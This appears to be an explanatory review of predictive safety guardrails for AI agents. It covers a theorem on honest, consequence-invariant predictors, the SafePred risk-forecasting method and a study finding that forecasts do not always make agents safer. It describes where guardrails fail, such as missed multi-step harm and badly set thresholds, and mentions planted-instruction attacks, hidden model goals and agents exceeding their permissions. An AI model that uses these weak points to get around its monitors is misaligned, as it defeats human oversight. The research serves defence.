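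The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead has the predictor take its own influence into account, but removes any reward for using that influence. Under *consequence-invariant training*, nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions depends on what happens when people use the predictions. The model learns from a fixed dataset. Engineers may add later events to the dataset for a future model, but they may not select the version whose forecasts came true most often in use.

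The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. A consistent forecast q satisfies

$$q = \hat P(\text{event} \mid do(\text{publish } q)).$$

The bank example has two solutions, 0.20 and 0.98. A separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. If there is no solution, the program can choose the forecast that comes closest to being one.

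The data also need preparation so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the writers' goals and claims. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said this on a certain date, and whether the product is safe is a separate question for the predictor.

#### What the theorem proves

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a guardrail in place:

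$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

All possible predictors can be grouped by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that R and C are small. They consider harms that would require very large errors or many coordinated ones, such as underestimating the risk of every step in a long plan. Very few predictors would make exactly those errors by chance, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward them for doing so. But training could make dangerous predictors more common by accident, and Bengio and colleagues assume that this effect is limited. They also acknowledge that the network could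 still have a hidden goal if it doesn't express that goal in words.

The theorem doesn't cover many ordinary failures of guardrails, including mistakes caused by too little data or computation. One wrong estimate can be enough for an agent to delete a database. The theorem compares the predictor with the best conclusion from the available data, not with the truth, and that conclusion may be wrong if a log has no examples of a certain harm. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, malicious inputs or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

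### SafePred's reported gains

Current guardrails use simpler methods. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for an agent that operates a computer. The model describes the immediate effect of a proposed action, its likely effect on the rest of the task, and any safety rules it would break. A fixed formula converts the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises both its action and its plan.

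The method aims to catch delayed harm. For example, an agent might get one project running by changing a computer's main Python version, but this can break other programs that rely on the old version.

The table gives results for an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OS-Harm tests desktop tasks, and WASP tests web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard judges actions by the current situation, without predicting their results. "Safe" is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent followed the safety rules.

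| Guardrail | OS-Harm, safe | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, safe | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On WASP, SafePred does much better than no guardrail, and its 21-point lead over HarmonyGuard in completed tasks is more than four standard errors. Its lead over HarmonyGuard in safety is only four tasks out of 84, which could be chance.

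The evidence on delayed harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues classified some OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent was safe on 93.2% of these without any guardrail and on 100% with SafePred. These percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks.

SafePred also classified individual steps in recorded WASP runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. That rate is tolerable in a test full of attacks, but if only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every harmful action.

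To reduce the cost, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,417 risk forecasts by larger models. This is one way to work around the shortage of logged harms, but the small model learns to reproduce the larger models' forecasts, including their mistakes. The forecasts were also for tasks from OS-Harm, the benchmark used to test the small model, so the test doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

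### Testing whether the forecasts help

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with four newer language models. In one setting, the agent had no forecasts, and in another, it could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. By default, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster.

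The digital safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent uses tools or data beyond its permissions. The household figures measure how often the agent completed a simulated task and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
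| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Enforced forecasts raised the digital safety score for all four agents, but task completion fell by 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Small differences mean little, since Qwen's score without forecasts varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three comparisons.

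Optional forecasts did not help overall, and they lowered Qwen's digital safety score by 3 to 6 points in all three comparisons. In some recorded runs, an agent received a forecast of zero risk, treated it as confirmation, and carried out its planned action without further checks.

The enforced guardrail also multiplied the average number of tokens per task by 6.3 on digital tasks and by 3.2 on household tasks.

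#### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks. When forecasting more than one action ahead, several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions, although their accuracy stayed fairly high. As in the base-rate example, a model can be accurate because it labels the many harmless actions correctly, even if it misses the harmful ones.

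This test is harder than a guardrail's task. The forecaster had to predict whether one particular later action would break a rule, which meant predicting both what the agent would do and what would follow. A guardrail only has to predict whether harm is coming, without identifying the step.

#### Corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering them before they reached the agent. The table shows some of the results for Qwen on digital tasks.

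| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain remained when unrelated text replaced the explanation. The guardrail still used the original judgement of whether an action was risky, so this doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. Four of the five alterations left that judgement unchanged. The explanations seem to have helped Qwen complete its tasks more than they helped it stay safe. Gemini did worse on both task completion and safety when it received unrelated text.

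Only the fifth alteration reversed the judgement, and it produced a higher safety score than normal forecasts did. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed guardrail blocks most of what the agent tries, and the agent breaks few rules because it does very little. Safety scores for guardrails are therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate.

In the sandbox test, the guardrail tried each action in a copy of the environment and judged the real result. Qwen's safety score was no higher than when the guardrail used forecasts, so better predictions of single actions might not have helped Qwen much. Checking one action at a time can miss harm that depends on what the agent does later.

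The threshold can also be wrong. In one household run, an agent was about to pour water next to a live power strip that it couldn't switch off. The forecaster scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed it. If these scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a needless block were more than twice as bad as the accident.

Lu and Bengio recommend using a predictor alongside other controls, including limited permissions, independent checks, monitoring and human approval. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the predictor could estimate the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service, and a person could make the decision if the estimate is high. Limited permissions can prevent some harms without a forecast, since an agent that has no permission to delete customer data can't delete it even if the risk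 estimate is wrong.
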